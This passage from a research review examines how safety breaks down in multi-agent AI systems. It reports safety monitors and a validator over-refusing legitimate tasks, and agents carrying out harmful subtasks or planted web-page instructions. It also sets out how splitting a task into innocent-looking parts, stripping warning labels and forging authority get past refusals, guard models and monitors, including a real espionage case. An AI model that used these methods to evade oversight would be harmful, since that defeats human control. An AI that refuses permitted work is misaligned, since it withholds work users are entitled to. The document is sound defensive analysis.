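Giving one model the whole instruction only partly solves the problem, since Sonnet 4.5 alone still caused harm on nearly three quarters of the tasks. When the user asked for help installing a software project that contained malicious code, both Claude models read the project's instructions and ran its setup script without first checking what the script did.

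Extra safeguards for single agents had mixed results. On 50 tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed every time, a safety warning in the system prompt reduced its attack success rate from 100% to 50%, but Sonnet 4.5's only fell from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, which monitors each action and the reasoning behind it, reduced the rate for one open agent from 100% to 24%. It did this partly by over-refusing, and in a separate test it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

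### When a wrongdoer splits the task

The users in OS-Blind are often victims who describe their situation honestly, but the system loses that description. A wrongdoer wants to hide the task's purpose and can split the task before any safeguarded model receives it.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built DecompBench to test this situation. Its 253 harmful tasks include tampering with audit records, altering invoices and stealing data. The agents work in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat service. In one condition, the agent receives the whole task. In the other, GPT-4o plays the attacker and splits the task into an average of six subtasks.

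In DecompBench's split condition, each subtask starts a new conversation, as if the attacker were using several accounts. The agent has no memory of earlier subtasks, and only changes to files, databases and other services carry over. No model under test receives the full task, whereas OS-Blind's orchestrator had the full instruction and could refuse it.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents, with these results:

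| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Full success, whole task | Full success, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

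Both measures are strict. A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any part of it, so each of the seven agents accepted every part of at least 83% of the tasks. Full success means passing every check on the outcome, such as whether a particular row appeared in the database. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, performed about three quarters of the checks.

Refusal rates are better evidence than success rates that splitting hides a purpose, because splitting also makes the work easier. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks but completed only 15.7% of them, and its success rate doubled when someone else had planned the steps. Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusal training removed. It refused none of them but didn't complete any. An attacker therefore gains a lot when a stronger model unwittingly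 helps.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the strongest models in the test, refused more of the split tasks than the others and completed fewer than most. Refusals account for only about 32% of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete and 26% of those that Opus 5 failed to complete. In the rest, the agents tried to do the work and made mistakes, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Better agents may make fewer such mistakes, so a company should not rely on them for protection.

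Separate classifiers did little better at recognising the parts. Kothamasu and colleagues showed three "guard models" (language models trained to flag unsafe text) each of the 1,522 subtasks on its own, without the original task or the neighbouring parts. The guards labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the subtasks benign. A human annotator who looked at 150 of them agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time, so the guards were not just missing obvious signs of harm.

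Each guard flagged about 40 to 50 subtasks, a small percentage of the total, but these could affect a larger percentage of the tasks. If every flagged subtask belonged to a different task, a guard would have caught part of up to a fifth of the 253 tasks. Blocking that part could make the attack fail, unless the attacker reworded it and tried again.

DecompBench shows what an attacker can achieve by trying to make every part of a task look innocent, but not how often ordinary delegation has the same effect. It also has only one run for each of the four agents other than GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, although the differences in refusal rates are much too large to be due to chance.

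Attackers have used the same approach on real organisations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's system divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to Claude subagents. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

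Besides splitting the task, the group's members told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to winning Claude's cooperation, so the case doesn't show how much the splitting contributed. The attack went on long enough for its pattern of activity to trigger detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

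### When an honest orchestrator changes the question

Orchestrators can also alter a task when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) compares a single model that searches the web with an orchestrator that delegates searches to copies of itself. Each copy receives only the question the orchestrator writes and returns only its final answer. Four models looked up the release years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, economic growth rates and the launch years of products.

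Delegation made little difference on facts from before the models' training data ended. The single model and an orchestrator that had to delegate every question both averaged 77% accuracy, while an orchestrator that could choose when to delegate scored 74%. On newer facts, which the models could not know without searching, the single model scored 75%, but the two orchestrators scored 66% and 64%.

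GPT-5 had the largest drop, on recent economic growth rates. It scored 89% as a single model, 43% when it could choose to delegate and 35% when it had to. But compulsory delegation scored higher than the single model in 10 of the 32 combinations of model, subject and period, and lower in 21.

Some of the errors arose because the orchestrator changed the question. One prompt asked for the release years of several titles, including *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The orchestrator, GPT-5, did not recognise the title and asked its subagent for the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that name. The correct book came up three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as its final answer.

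In another case, a user's list included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked a subagent about the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly replied that the song came out in 2015. Checking the subagent's work would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the question. Only comparing the question with the user's list could have revealed it.

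GPT-5 was far less accurate at guessing what kind of work a title referred to when the book was new. When it had to delegate and specified the kind of work, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for books from 2026. When it worked alone and wrote its own search queries, it was right 91% of the time for older books and 63% of the time for those from 2026. A single model can also correct a bad guess using the search results, whereas a subagent has no information about which details came from the user and which the orchestrator added.

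Information was also lost when subagents reported back. When a website blocked access to a page, the single models answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The orchestrator often could not tell that the search had encountered a problem. Telling subagents to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 35% to 44% under compulsory delegation, but lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 73% to 64%.

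Blocked pages and other problems contributed to the errors, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how often orchestrators change a question's meaning. Stojanovska and colleagues used only harmless questions, but their examples show that an orchestrator may add false details as well as leave out true ones. An orchestrator that can mislabel an unfamiliar novel as a film might also label an unexplained file transfer as a routine backup in its instructions to the subagent.

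A ban on adding details would prevent such mistakes but reduce accuracy somewhat, because the added details sometimes help. When a user asked about *Sebring*, a 2016 novel, the orchestrator added the name of its author, Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book.

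## How text gains authority as it passes between models

Passing a request to another model can remove a warning sign even if the wording stays the same, because the request now comes from a different source. When an orchestrator delegates a task, its message normally appears where a user's message would. The subagent may then mistake the orchestrator's own decision, or text the orchestrator took from a web page, for a user's instruction.

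Text that has no authority in one model's conversation can gain a user's authority in another's. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gives no authority to a model's own output, which is stored as "assistant" messages. Suppose an orchestrator writes "Send the file to the printer." That sentence can't override anything in the orchestrator's own conversation, but if the system copies it into a subagent's conversation as a user message, it ranks as a user's instruction. A message in the user role doesn't necessarily come from a user, since OpenAI also describes the role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

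### From a web page to an action

Suppose the marketing manager in the customer list example asks the assistant to prepare for a meeting with the firm that prints the catalogue. The assistant now has a research agent as well as a mail agent. An attacker has added a line to the printer's website saying that clients must send their customer list to a certain address before any meeting.

| Reader | What it receives | How the text ranks | What it cannot see |
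|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | The whole page | Tool output, with no authority | Whether the line is genuine |
| Orchestrator | A summary saying that the printer needs the list before the meeting | Information from a subagent | The page, and how the line looked on it |
| Mail agent | An instruction to send the list to the address | A user's instruction | The page, the summary and the manager's request |
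| Mail tool | A file and an address | A call from a permitted account | Any reason for sending the file |

The list can leave the company even if every model follows its rules. The research agent reported the line without acting on it. The orchestrator treated the report as information and decided for itself that preparing for the meeting meant sending the list. The mail agent followed an instruction from the orchestrator, which was entitled to give it. A rule against obeying instructions in tool results might never apply, because the added line is worded as a statement about what the printer requires rather than an instruction.

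The summary dropped "according to the website", which made the claim seem more credible. The orchestrator then turned the claim into an order, which gave the text authority. These are separate problems. The manager has not agreed to send the list, even if the printer really did want it. The address could also belong to someone else, even if the manager had approved sending the list to the printer.

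*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of how models rank conflicting instructions, has notation that makes the change of authority precise. A model's context is a sequence of messages, each with a privilege level:

C = [(m₀, ℓ₀), …, (mₙ, ℓₙ)], with system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool.

The symbol ≻ means "outranks". In the example, the summary is at the tool level in the orchestrator's context, and the new instruction is at the user level in the mail agent's context. The ordering compares messages only within one context, so it can't represent that a user-level message in one context came from a tool-level message in another.

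An orchestrator can pass a subagent more than a bare task, although *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant framework, calls the interface between them "fundamentally a prompt". In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the orchestrator can attach background notes, such as a list of mathematical statements known to be false, with counterexamples. An office assistant could attach the original web page in the same way.

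Subagents in *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models manage delegation, inherit the parent's permissions by default, as they do in Claude Code. In the trial feature that OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes, all agents have the same tools, and subagents can create further subagents with no fixed limit on depth. A claim from a web page can therefore pass through several agents, with a new speaker each time, and reach one that has all the permissions of the first. That agent is likely to become a confused deputy.

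### When a claim gains credibility

"Semantic laundering" is a name for the change in credibility. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, write the justification, or warrant, for a proposition P as

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩,

where O is the set of observations that support P and I is the set of inference rules that lead from them to P. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new rule that someone has validated independently. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly supported proposition passes through a trusted interface, such as a tool call, and the system treats the output as well supported although no such step took place.

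In one example, a language model suggests with a confidence of 0.65 that a patient has pneumonia. A developer has packaged that model as an "expert" tool, and the surrounding program records every tool result as an observation, so the system may then state the diagnosis as a fact. An auditor who asked why would learn only that the expert tool recommended it. Similarly, GPT-5's subagent guessed that a 2026 novel was released in 1913, and GPT-5 gave the user that guess as the answer.

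Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a theorem, which rests on three assumptions about how a system works:

- It treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable.
- It accepts tool results as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
- It lets text written by a model influence how firmly it asserts a claim.

A model may make a claim, p₁, and then consult a tool that contains another model, which returns a second claim, p₂. The system treats p₂ as an observation and uses it to raise the status of p₁, even though it has gained no new evidence about the world. Romanchuk and Bondar call this circular and argue that a better second model would not help.

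The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. If a system counts every tool result as an observation, it follows almost immediately that a guess can count as one. Romanchuk and Bondar give sample code but no experiments, so it is unclear how many deployed systems work this way.

Calling one model's check of another "circular" is also too strong, since two human witnesses don't reason in a circle just because both are human. The value of the check depends on whether both models could make the same mistake for the same reason. Two copies of one model reading the same summary probably could, but a different model that opens the original page might catch the error. A more able or more independent checker can therefore be worth having, even though it can't replace evidence.

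The proposed remedy is to label tools by type. An "observer", such as a sensor or a database query, returns observations of the world. A "computation", such as sorting, transforms those observations. A "generator", such as a language model, produces propositions that the system must never record as observations. These labels would have stopped the system from recording the pneumonia guess as a fact.

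Labelling information by the tool that delivered it would help less with the printer's website, because a tool that fetches the page observes only that the page contains a sentence, which may be false. And if a research agent correctly copies a figure from a company's accounts, the figure is still treated as weak evidence because a model delivered it. Orchestrated systems get most of their information through models, so they would need to keep a link to the original source, such as the accounts, as well as a label for the tool.

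Models also accept claims from tools less readily than the argument implies. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same wrong claim in different parts of a model's context while the model worked on school-level mathematics. In this test, models rarely corrected the claim explicitly when it appeared as their own earlier thought, but often did when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory. They adopted claims from these outside sources at most 3.3% of the time.

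But a single instruction to trust the claim without checking it removed this resistance, and a developer who wants subagents to work quickly could easily include one. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, since the model can redo the sum, whereas the mail agent can't work out from its own knowledge what the printer requires. Semantic laundering is therefore most likely with facts that the downstream model can't verify.

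### When an agent remembers a claim but not its source

A claim can also gain authority within a single agent that saves notes and reads them later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers related to agents that store what they learn as memories, skills or working rules. It describes a typical progression in which an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, then a policy, which gives the agent authority to use a tool. Along the way, the agent may lose the text's provenance, the record of where it came from and who is responsible for it.

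Suppose the assistant saves a note that the printer receives the customer list before meetings. Three months later, the note reads like company practice. The manager's request is gone, and the printer may have repaired its website. If the earlier meeting went well, the agent also seems to have evidence that the rule works. Chen and colleagues warn that an update's local success shows only that it was useful and does not give permission to reuse it more widely.

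The original note can be true and well meant. The manager might really have approved sending the list to the printer once, for one catalogue. If the agent stores this as "send the list to the printer", a one-time approval becomes a standing one. A filter for harmful content would find nothing wrong with either version.

Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store a piece of text from permission to let it influence a later decision, which they call activation authority. An assistant could keep the note as a record of what happened without being allowed to act on it. The distinction is sensible, but a system can't apply it without a record of where the note came from.

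Cleaning up afterwards is harder because deleting the note leaves behind any rules or summaries the agent has derived from it. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on screening memories and blocking bad ones, but little evidence on repairing what an agent had already derived from them. Their survey describes how provenance can disappear but doesn't estimate how often.

### How names sway an orchestrator

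Subagents also report back to an orchestrator, which has to decide which of them to believe. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether subagents' display names affect this decision. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks built from 30 scenarios, such as a poisoned software add-on or a web page with hidden instructions. The orchestrator can't change files itself. It can consult four subagents and must choose which of them may act.

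One of the four subagents has a risky goal, such as ignoring danger or carrying out the planted attack, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator sees a list describing each subagent. Depending on the task, the list may leave out the subagent's identity or give its model, its tier (a top model or a cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The researchers could falsify these descriptions.

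They tested eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with up to three harnesses, the programs that run agents and pass messages between them. This produced 27,826 valid runs. A language model graded them and agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 96. Under OpenCode, the harness in which all eight orchestrators ran, false labels had these effects:

| What the false label changed | Outcome measured | True label | False label |
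|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Model family | Risky response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | Risky subagent received part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | Orchestrator included the risky subagent in its first call | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier | Risky subagent carried out the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

Labels had a large effect on whom the orchestrator consulted and a smaller effect on who ended up in control. Some of the difference may be due to changes in the models' behaviour, because in the pairs of runs that Mao and colleagues print as examples, the set of models behind the labels changed along with the labels.

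When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let the risky subagent act in 72.0% of cases, on average across the 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness. The figure ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%.

That average covers only the runs in which a contradiction arrived, and many runs had none. Nothing contradicted any response in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. Ignoring contradictions more often also did not necessarily lead to more harm. Under OpenCode, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 ignored them most often, in 92.0% and 100.0% of cases, but had the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task.

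When all four subagents had reported, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so after that action.

Mao and colleagues then tried several defences with one orchestrator, Minimax M3. Hiding the subagents' identities improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses, including how often the orchestrator noticed a risk. But the final harm score improved in only one harness, from 16.7 to 14.4, and got slightly worse in the other two.

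Proving that the identities were genuine raised the harm score in all three harnesses, with the largest increase, from 17.6 to 24.1, under OpenCode. Proof of identity establishes who is speaking, but the orchestrator seems to have taken it as a reason to believe what the speaker said. A system that labels messages with their verified origins would need to keep a model from making the same mistake.

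### Do agents trust one another too much?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that all 18 models they tested carried out a harmful command passed on by another agent, although one had refused it when it came directly and three had refused it when it came in a retrieved document. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because only three different models had refused by either route. The other 15 had already complied both ways, so their results can't show whether a command is more effective when it comes from another agent. A model also counted as vulnerable if it complied once in up to 18 attempts.

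The setting also differed. The receiving agent's only job was to execute whatever the calling agent sent, and the command arrived without the text that the attackers had used to persuade the model in the other tests. The agent's job description, or the absence of that suspicious text, could explain the result just as well as trust in another agent.

A later experiment found that the validating model was too suspicious. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain in which a researcher agent summarised a document containing a forged approval, and a validator agent decided whether a task should go ahead. The validator received the summary without being told its source, which should make a false claim more credible. Across 60 tasks, each run three times, the validator never approved an unsafe one.

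However, the validator also blocked about half of the legitimate tasks (59.3% in one condition and 49.1% in another) because the claim of prior approval looked suspicious. The researchers then added an agent that removed such claims before the validator read the summary. Wrongly blocked tasks fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the validator now approved three of the 72 unsafe attempts (4.2%), because the forged approval had been a reason to refuse. A separate permission check still stopped all three.

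The study used a single model, Gemma 4 31B, and a validator whose only job was to look for problems, while Lupinacci and colleagues used an agent meant only to obey. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent's assigned job may matter more than any general tendency to trust other agents, although neither varied the job while keeping everything else fixed.

### Developers' rules, and what training can add

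Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, an agent's authority depends on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. An orchestrator can therefore give its subagents orders, but their replies count as information. This protects the orchestrator from a subagent that replies with a command, but gives subagents no similar protection from the orchestrator's orders.

Claude should also generally follow an operator's unusual instructions without being given a reason, if a legitimate business could plausibly have one. Anthropic compares this to a new employee following a manager's instructions, and says Claude should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. The mail agent might well give the instruction about the printer the benefit of the doubt, since businesses often send lists to printers. But operators earn this trust partly by agreeing to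 Anthropic's usage policies and accepting responsibility for how they use Claude, which the person who tampered with the website has not done.

Claude need not follow instructions from an agent on the other side of a negotiation, and can treat that agent with suspicion if it behaves badly. Anthropic expects to publish more guidance on systems with several models, where roles may be ambiguous.

OpenAI's ranking has no separate level for other agents, but a higher-ranking instruction can grant authority to quoted text. A developer could therefore pass the orchestrator's tasks to a subagent as quoted text and specify in a developer message which ones the subagent may follow. The mail agent, for example, might accept the orchestrator's instructions about wording and timing but not treat its messages as proof that someone has approved a transfer.

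One of Anthropic's rules about user messages suggests where to draw that line. If text in a user's message is presented as coming from the operator, Claude should normally trust it only as much as it trusts the user, but can be less wary if following the text would make Claude more cautious. A subagent could likewise accept a new restriction from any agent and ask for better evidence before accepting a new permission. Anthropic does not extend the rule to orchestrators.

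It is less clear whether training can make models keep to such rules. *The Self-Correction Illusion* found that changing only the label on a claim greatly changed how models treated it, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that the style of a text can outweigh its label. The researchers in the 2026 study put the same passages of web text under five different role labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise each role from a model's internal states. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When label and style pointed to different roles, the model's internal states followed the style, and injected text took on the privileges of the role it imitated.

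The two findings are compatible, because a label can affect the model when the wording stays fixed and still have less influence than wording that strongly resembles another role. This is a problem for delegation, since a well-written subtask closely resembles a user's request. Even with a new "agent" label, the model might treat the subtask as a user's request because of what it has learned about how users write.

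*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes replacing the short, fixed list of roles with as many privilege levels as a system needs, set at runtime, and provides a benchmark of conflicting instructions. With these levels, a developer could rank an orchestrator below the user and above a web page. But a delegated message may combine the user's words, the orchestrator's guess and a line from a website, and no single level suits all three. Separate taint labels, which follow data from an untrusted source, might handle the mixture better.

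A ranking also has no effect when only one instruction is present. The mail agent is told to send the list and never told not to, so it could comply even if the orchestrator ranked very low. The company would need to supply a competing rule, like the system prompt in an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The mail agent would then have grounds to refuse the planted request. But it would also refuse when the marketing manager really had approved sending the list, unless the approval arrived in a form that the orchestrator could not have made up.

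## What a later check can still find out

A company might try to make up for the information a rewriter loses by adding a better check after it, such as a more accurate classifier or a more suspicious subagent. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how well this can work. Rewriting a text can't add evidence about a question if that text was the rewriter's only source of evidence.

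### Why the original is never worse evidence

Let H indicate whether a request is harmful, X be the original request with all its context, and Y be the rewritten version. Suppose Y depends on H only through X, meaning the rewriter may make random choices about wording but has no information about the request except X.

The mutual information between H and X is the average amount by which reading X reduces uncertainty about H:

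I(H;X) = U(H) − U(H|X).

U(H) is the uncertainty before reading X, in bits, and U(H|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The inequality is then

I(H;Y) ≤ I(H;X).

The two sides are equal only if the rewrite keeps everything in X that bears on H. A short rewrite can therefore be as good as the original if it drops only details irrelevant to H.

The same limit applies to the decisions a check makes. Take any check that reads Y. Someone who has X could put it through the same rewriter and then apply the same check. If q(y|x) is the chance that the rewriter turns x into y, and d(y) is the chance that the check blocks y, this procedure blocks x with probability

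Σ q(y|x) d(y), summed over all possible rewrites y.

A check that sees the original request can rewrite it the same way the first model did, then apply the best check for rewritten requests. It would make the same mistakes equally often, so the best check on the original must be at least as good as the best check on the rewrite. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this argument to messages between language models, citing Cover and Thomas's 2006 textbook for the data processing inequality.

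A check can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and companies will weigh these mistakes differently. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of evidence across all possible ways of weighting mistakes. One source is more informative than another if any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the second source can be generated from the first alone, as a rewrite is from the original. With only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless, the comparison comes down to the two kinds of error, as Blackwell (1953) noted in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. At any false-alarm rate a company accepts, the best check on the original misses no more harmful requests than the best check on the rewrite.

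### An example with 10,000 requests

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. A triggering cue appears in 80% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, and nothing else in the text helps tell the two apart. The rewriter drops the cue 90% of the time, whether or not the request is harmful.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the cue | 80 | 8 |
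| Harmful, without the cue | 20 | 92 |
| Harmless, with the cue | 198 | about 20 |
| Harmless, without the cue | 9,702 | about 9,880 |

A check that blocks every request with the cue catches 80 harmful requests if it is run on the originals and 8 if it is run on the rewrites. The cue is as good a sign of harm as before, since about 29% of the requests that contain it are harmful in both cases. But after rewriting, the absence of the cue is almost no evidence that a request is harmless. The probability that a request without it is harmful rises from 20/9,722, or 0.21%, to 92/9,972, or 0.92%, which is close to the 1% probability for a request that hasn't been checked.

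The uncertainty about whether a request is harmful starts at 0.081 bits. Reading the original request removes an average of 0.036 bits, or 45%, while reading the rewrite removes 0.003 bits, less than 4%.

Making the later check stricter is a poor substitute for the lost cue. To catch 80 harmful requests from the rewrites, the check would have to randomly block about 78% of the requests without the cue. It would then block about 7,750 harmless requests, compared with 198 for the check on the originals.

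A simple count of mistakes would not show this difference. Blocking nothing makes 100 mistakes, while blocking every original with the cue makes 218, because harmless requests are much more common. A company uses such a check because it considers a missed harmful request worse than a false alarm, and Blackwell's comparison covers that preference.

A company that moves a check from before the rewriter to after it may also underestimate how many of the requests that pass are harmful. If it still assumes that a request without the cue has a 0.21% chance of being harmful, its estimate is less than a quarter of the true figure.

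*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how models respond when a warning disappears in this way. Models acting as safety monitors received a risky action and a note claiming it was authorised. When the note marked the claim as unverified, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions and Qwen2.5-14B approved 9%. Without the mark, they approved 60% and 98%. Some other monitors approved most of the actions even with the mark.

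Ordinary processing was enough to remove the warning. In a separate test, five models that compressed notes for storage dropped the claim's unverified status in 36% to 90% of cases. When a summariser and a memory compressor processed the notes before three monitors read them, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%. In such a system, a missing "unverified" mark is weak evidence that anyone has verified the claim, but the monitors treated it as reassuring.

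With the mark, the monitors rejected 47% to 100% of the safe requests, so it had not made them good at telling risky actions from safe ones. After the processing, they rejected none of the safe requests. A better summariser preserved wording about verification 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions.

### Why a second check may catch nothing new

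Suppose the company in the example checks both the originals and the rewrites. The second check catches 8 harmful requests, but the first has already caught all of them. The other 20 never contained the cue, so they pass both checks.

Companies often estimate the protection from several checks by multiplying their miss rates, which is valid only if the checks fail independently. If the rewriter kept every cue, each check would miss 20% of the 100 harmful requests. Multiplying the rates predicts that 4 would escape both checks, but 20 would escape because both checks would miss the same ones. In a 2026 discussion of layered safeguards, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly notes that if an input classifier can't read Telugu written in another script, the output classifier probably can't either.

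Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication rule on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language-model judges. All evaluated the proposed action rather than the conversation that led to it.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted to escape both | Escaped both |
|---|---|---|---|
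| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To compare such pairs, Yang calculated how many independent checks would give the same protection:

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of actions that escape every check and g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. The two judges were worth 1.32 independent checks, while the rules and one judge were worth 2.06.

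Judges may fail together because some actions are hard for any model to assess. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the excess shared failures to difficulty, depending on how difficulty was measured, and could not explain the rest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were accurate or came from the same developer. But using judges from different developers gave little extra protection in Yang's tests.

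Improving one check may not improve the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that had escaped any combination of three judges.

The good result for combining rules with a judge also has limits. Only seven actions got past both checks, which is too few to prove that the checks fail independently, and no attacker was trying to evade both. The rules missed 52.9% of actions in a collection they were not designed for. Putting both checks after a rewriter would give them a new way to fail together, since neither could use evidence that the rewriter had dropped.

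### When a later check has new evidence

The inequality no longer limits the later check if the upstream model adds evidence from outside X. In the customer list example, the orchestrator might look up the employee's record, find that the employee has resigned, and include that fact in the mail agent's instruction. The instruction would then contain a warning sign that the request lacked.

An orchestrator's general knowledge from training can help a later check even when it adds no new evidence about the particular request. For example, the orchestrator might recognise a typical phishing email and label it as one in the subtask, as GPT-5 did in one of the OS-Blind tasks. The best possible check could have drawn that conclusion from the original email, but an actual check might lack the knowledge to do so.

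A check on the "original" can also find out more if it reads the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. If a user types "send it to her as well", a check that reads only that message can't tell what is being sent or to whom. A rewriter with access to the conversation might turn the message into an instruction that names the customer list and the recipient. The rewrite would then be better evidence of the user's intent than the latest message, though no better than the whole conversation.

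The downstream model may discover new facts while it works. For instance, the mail agent might find that the address belongs to a competitor. Suppose that in the 10,000-request example such a fact turns up for half of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, regardless of whether the cue was present. A check that blocks a request if it finds either the fact or the cue would block 54 harmful requests and about 119 harmless ones when it reads the rewrites, compared with 90 harmful and about 295 harmless when it reads the originals.

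The new fact helps a later check catch requests that never contained the cue, but it doesn't make the original request redundant. Blackwell proved that if one source is more informative than another in this sense, it remains so when the same independent evidence is added to both.

### When a shorter or clearer text helps

Real checks fall short of the best possible check. A model may overlook a warning in a long conversation or fail to understand the language the warning is written in. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, allow for such limits by measuring only the information that a given type of observer can use. Their measure uses the best predictor within a restricted family, such as the models that a company can afford to run, rather than the best imaginable predictor.

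Processing can increase this usable information. An encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but only the second is useful to someone who can't break the code. In the same way, a rewriter that translates a request into English could help a classifier that reads only English.

Extra text can also mislead a weak check. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a single-case version of the measure, which is negative when a model would predict better by ignoring its input. Anthropic found that one of its classifiers did better with less text.

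Tran and Kiela similarly allow for models that use long contexts poorly. They compared single models with several multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, giving each the same reasoning budget. The single model did best, or about as well as the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. *PACE* (2026) points out that the theoretical limit assumes both a fixed budget and a single model that copes with the full context. A company can break the first assumption by giving the later check a larger budget.

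How much a later check can find out also depends on the kind of rewriting. Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, measured how far apart political claims with different truth ratings stayed as agents rewrote them. A neutral report left the distance almost unchanged, and a critical assessment reduced it by 10.3%. In a second sample, the distance grew by about 45% when an agent looked for reasons to believe the claims, but the final ratings also shifted towards "true". A greater distance therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.

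Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that a downstream model can lose much of its accuracy when it cannot see the original problem. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built chains in which each stage normally saw only the previous stage's output. In the worst case, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems this way, compared with 55.5% when every stage also saw the original problem and 79.5% in a single call. Filler text of similar length did not help in a control test on another set of problems, and showing half of the original problem recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

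When the upstream stage was told to list the quantities and the question, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 percentage points in a three-stage chain. Telling that stage to include "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss to 7.0 points. An orchestrator could likewise be told to pass on the relationships between subtasks, such as the link between an exported table and the address that will receive it.

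If a math problem is missing a quantity, the model may be unable to solve it, which can reveal the gap. A delegated task may give no such signal, because a mail agent can send a file without any information about where it came from. The agent also can't reliably infer the missing purpose, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed reconstructions in OS-Blind illustrate.

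## The confused deputy, and what capabilities can and cannot fix

A later check can't recover information that a rewriter dropped from a request, but a permission check may not need that information. An employee's permission to read the salary table doesn't depend on how anyone phrased the question. The check must still use the right person's permissions, which is easy to get wrong when one program acts for many people. Programmers faced this problem decades before language models existed.

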